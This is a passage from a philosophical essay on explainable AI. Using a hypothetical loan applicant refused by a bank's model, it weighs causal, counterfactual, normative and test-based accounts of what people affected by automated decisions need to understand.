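Some philosophers would reject the second premise because they think we can understand some things without knowing any causes. In Lange's strawberry example, the mother cannot give her three children equal shares because 23 is not divisible by 3. Similarly, the bank's model refuses everyone whose income and savings are both under 30, whatever else is on the form. Two numbers under 30 add to less than 60, the bonus adds at most 4, and debt only lowers the score. Someone who follows this reasoning, which is just arithmetic, understands why no such applicant gets a loan.

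But Sara is asking about a single event. Even the mother's failure depended on something that could have been different, since she would have succeeded with 24 strawberries. Anyone who thinks "cause" is the wrong word here can, as with a model's inputs, restate the premise in terms of what made a difference.

Páez argues more broadly in *Axe the X in XAI* that the main theories of scientific explanation, including those that do not mention causes, fit neural networks badly. On one of these theories, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. Páez objects that the weights of a trained network are particular facts about an artefact built for one purpose, not general laws.

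Páez also poses a dilemma for anyone who says that every network's outputs have an explanation. If "explanation" means whatever causes produced an output, known or unknown, the claim is trivial and doesn't help Sara. If it means a true description that someone could give her, Páez thinks the claim is false, partly because many different sets of weights can predict equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced the output. This reason is unconvincing when the bank has its own model, because the bank can read the weights from a file even if the training data don't determine them.

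### Different aims for different people

Páez would prefer the field to aim for understanding, judged by how successfully a person uses the system. This measure suits a doctor who works with a diagnostic model every day. But the bank uses its model on Sara, so success for her would have to mean something other than using it well, such as getting the bank to correct a mistake.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes four types of explanation, each with its own standard of success. The last column applies each type to Sara's bank.

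| Type | What it is for | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Exposing a model's inner mechanisms | An engineer looking for the fault that drops a digit from people's savings |
| Explication | Making an output understandable | Sara, after her refusal |
| Expectation | Forming stable generalisations about a model | A branch manager who wants to know which customers the model will refuse |
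| Role | Justifying the use of a model in its social setting | A regulator who asks why the bank uses this model at all |

This pluralism does not conflict with an interest in causes, because Yao bases it on Woodward's theory. Each type of explanation points to a different place where someone could intervene. The engineer can change the code, and the regulator may be able to stop the bank from using the model. They may all want to know about causes, but Baron's definition covers only the inputs. Yao notes that if someone asks why a model classifies pictures as it does, the relevant cause may be a feature of the picture or the mix of labels in the training data. These answers are useful to different people, and only the feature of the picture is a cause in Baron's sense.

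Chou and colleagues also want explanations to fit their readers, and say that doctors and the public need different information. This makes it hard to defend any single aim as central to the whole field. The claim that causal understanding should be central is more plausible if we limit it to people affected by a model, but they too have several aims.

### What recourse requires

Sara's most practical aim is probably to get a loan next time. The bank told her that she would have got one with another 4 in income. Suppose she gets a pay rise of only 2, and saves the extra 2 over the following year. Her income is now 62 and her savings are 22, so she has 64 points and gets a loan. The rise added 2 points directly and another 2 through her savings. The bank's statement was true of its model but overstated the pay rise she needed, because it held her savings fixed. Such side effects can also work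 against her, as when she emptied her savings to reduce her debt.

In earlier work with colleagues, Karimi therefore proposed adding causal relationships among a person's circumstances to counterfactual explanations. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) similarly connects a trained model to an expert's causal model of the concepts involved, and measures the total effect of changing a concept, including effects that pass through other concepts. If Sara saves whatever extra she earns, each extra thousand in income has a total effect of 2 points, although its direct effect is only 1. The total effect is more useful to her for predicting what a pay rise would do. But the direct effect is better for judging how the bank's model uses income, because the total effect also depends on Sara's habits.

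Someone has to supply the causal model of Sara's life and may get it wrong. She would need a rise of about 2.7 if she saved only half of it, and the full 4 if she saved none. Chou and colleagues describe two methods that Karimi and colleagues developed for cases where causal knowledge is incomplete. One assumes that random influences have a simple form and averages over many possible equations. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action. On synthetic data, these methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored the uncertainty. This is encouraging, but researchers know the true causes in data they generate themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would work for real borrowers.

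In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Beckers holds that explanations that guide action are causal. Sara's experience with her savings supports this, but the causes she needs to know include facts about her own life, which Baron deliberately sets aside. An explanation of what caused the model's output therefore provides only part of what a person needs to decide how to respond.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* focuses even less on the individual decision. It argues that to plan effectively, people need to know the institution's rules and what generally causes outcomes such as repaying a loan, but not the causal history of a particular decision. Such explanations also discourage gaming. If a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can rise in the ranking by building a gym without making its students any better off. By contrast,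 a loan applicant who learns what helps people repay has a reason to become a safer borrower instead of just improving her score.

But this knowledge may not get her a loan. Sara could take a budgeting course that makes her more likely to repay, and the bank would still refuse her because its form has no box for the course. Vredenburgh also wants people to learn an institution's rules, because the institution may favour some routes to a good outcome over others. Sara would then know that the bank rewards savings and ignores budgeting courses.

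### Causes that are bad reasons

Suppose the bank took 5 points from anyone who applied after midnight. The hour would cause some refusals, and the bank could truthfully say so. But an applicant who learned this would still not know whether the rule was defensible.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if we cannot give a sensible description of its rules, and nonintuitive if we can describe them but cannot see why they should be as they are. A list of causes makes a model less inscrutable, but the midnight rule might still seem as strange as before. People usually judge such a rule by whether it makes intuitive sense. Selbst and Barocas argue that this is unsatisfactory because institutions often value machine learning for finding patterns that defy intuition. They recommend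 asking how the institution developed the model. For example, we could ask the bank whether night-time applicants really repay less often, and whether it noticed that many of them are nurses on late shifts.

Intuition is sometimes enough to tell whether the cause of a model's output is a good reason for it. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour. An explanation tool called ReX revealed that the model had relied on the eyeball in the picture instead of the tumour. The eyeball caused the output, but it is obviously a bad reason for the diagnosis. Because the diagnosis was right, checking it would not have revealed the problem. This shows what causal understanding can contribute, but the example works only because people already know that eyeballs are not evidence of tumours.

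Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to more than causal explanations. The right rests on their interest in being able to represent themselves to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid. They need to plan around the rules, to have a say in what the rules are, and to hold institutions to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh thinks the last two tasks require normative explanations, which state a rule and the main reasons in its favour. Some employers, for instance, use credit scores in hiring as a sign of trustworthiness, although it is doubtful that they are one. An applicant who knew that her credit score caused her rejection, but not what the employer took it to show, would not be in a good position to object.

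One might reply that evidence of wrongdoing is enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. A clue about the cause was enough to start this challenge, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family and would probably not have recognised the clue's importance.

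In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that an explanation of an automated decision need not describe the system's inner workings. It is often enough for the explanation to state a few considerations, in the way people state their beliefs and aims, and to let us predict what the system will do. Zerilli thinks we should judge automated decisions by the standard we apply to human ones. When a council bans tall buildings, it can justify the decision by saying that it wants to protect nearby recreational areas, and nobody expects it to explain what happened in its members' brains. Similarly, Zerilli argues that a prisoner could challenge the legality of a high risk score if he learned that the assessment tool associated his Hispanic heritage, and his sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality.

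The prisoner's challenge depends on whether those factors really influenced his score. Zerilli relies on prediction to check this, but the loan broker who thought titles mattered could also predict the bank's decisions well. If the broker persuaded Sara to contest a rule about titles, she would be objecting to a rule the bank does not have.

The need to judge decisions is a better argument for causal understanding than the argument from the nature of understanding. People cannot judge the reasons for a decision if they are wrong about what those reasons were. But they also need standards for telling good reasons from bad ones, and a list of causes does not supply these. On this view, causal understanding is necessary for judging decisions but is not the ultimate aim.

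### Testing models instead of explaining them

Some critics would rather test opaque models than explain them to the public. Afroogh and colleagues compare such models to the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still do not fully understand how it works, but people have used it safely for decades because clinical tests have shown that it works. They want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems in a similar way, so that users can rely on the results without understanding the systems.

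They also cite evidence against relying on explanations to protect people from bad models. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. This figure alone does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy, since the biased advice could have caused the drop.

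The comparison with medicine works best for people who are deciding whether to rely on a model. Tests can show a patient whether a painkiller is likely to help. Sara's position is different because the bank relies on the model, while she can be harmed by its mistakes. Suppose tests show that the model is right for 95% of applicants. That may satisfy the bank, but the model is still wrong for 50 people in every 1,000, and Sara cannot tell from the test results whether she is one of them.

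Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanations in practice. That may be true for someone who only wants correct predictions. But even if the bank was right that Sara would not have repaid, she would still want to know what she could change.

Tests can answer some questions that causal understanding cannot. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult, if not impossible, to extract, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Comparing refusal rates between Alex's group and other applicants was such a test, and it revealed a disadvantage that his own list of causes could not. However, good results for groups do not settle individual complaints. If the bank's software misread Sara's savings, equal refusal rates across the city would not make her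 refusal correct.

Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their argument is a reason to ask what a particular person needs an explanation for, but it does not rule out a narrower right for people who have a decision to contest or something they could change.

A bank could also avoid part of the problem by using a model that people can understand directly. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, prefer this to explaining opaque models. They warn that it sometimes means accepting a less accurate model, and they want institutions to face that trade-off openly. Suppose an opaque model would refuse 40 good borrowers, none of whom could successfully challenge the refusal, while a simple formula would refuse 60. Everyone the formula refuses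 could see the rule and look for grounds to object. If more than 20 of the 60 persuaded the bank to change its decision, the formula would leave fewer good borrowers without a loan.
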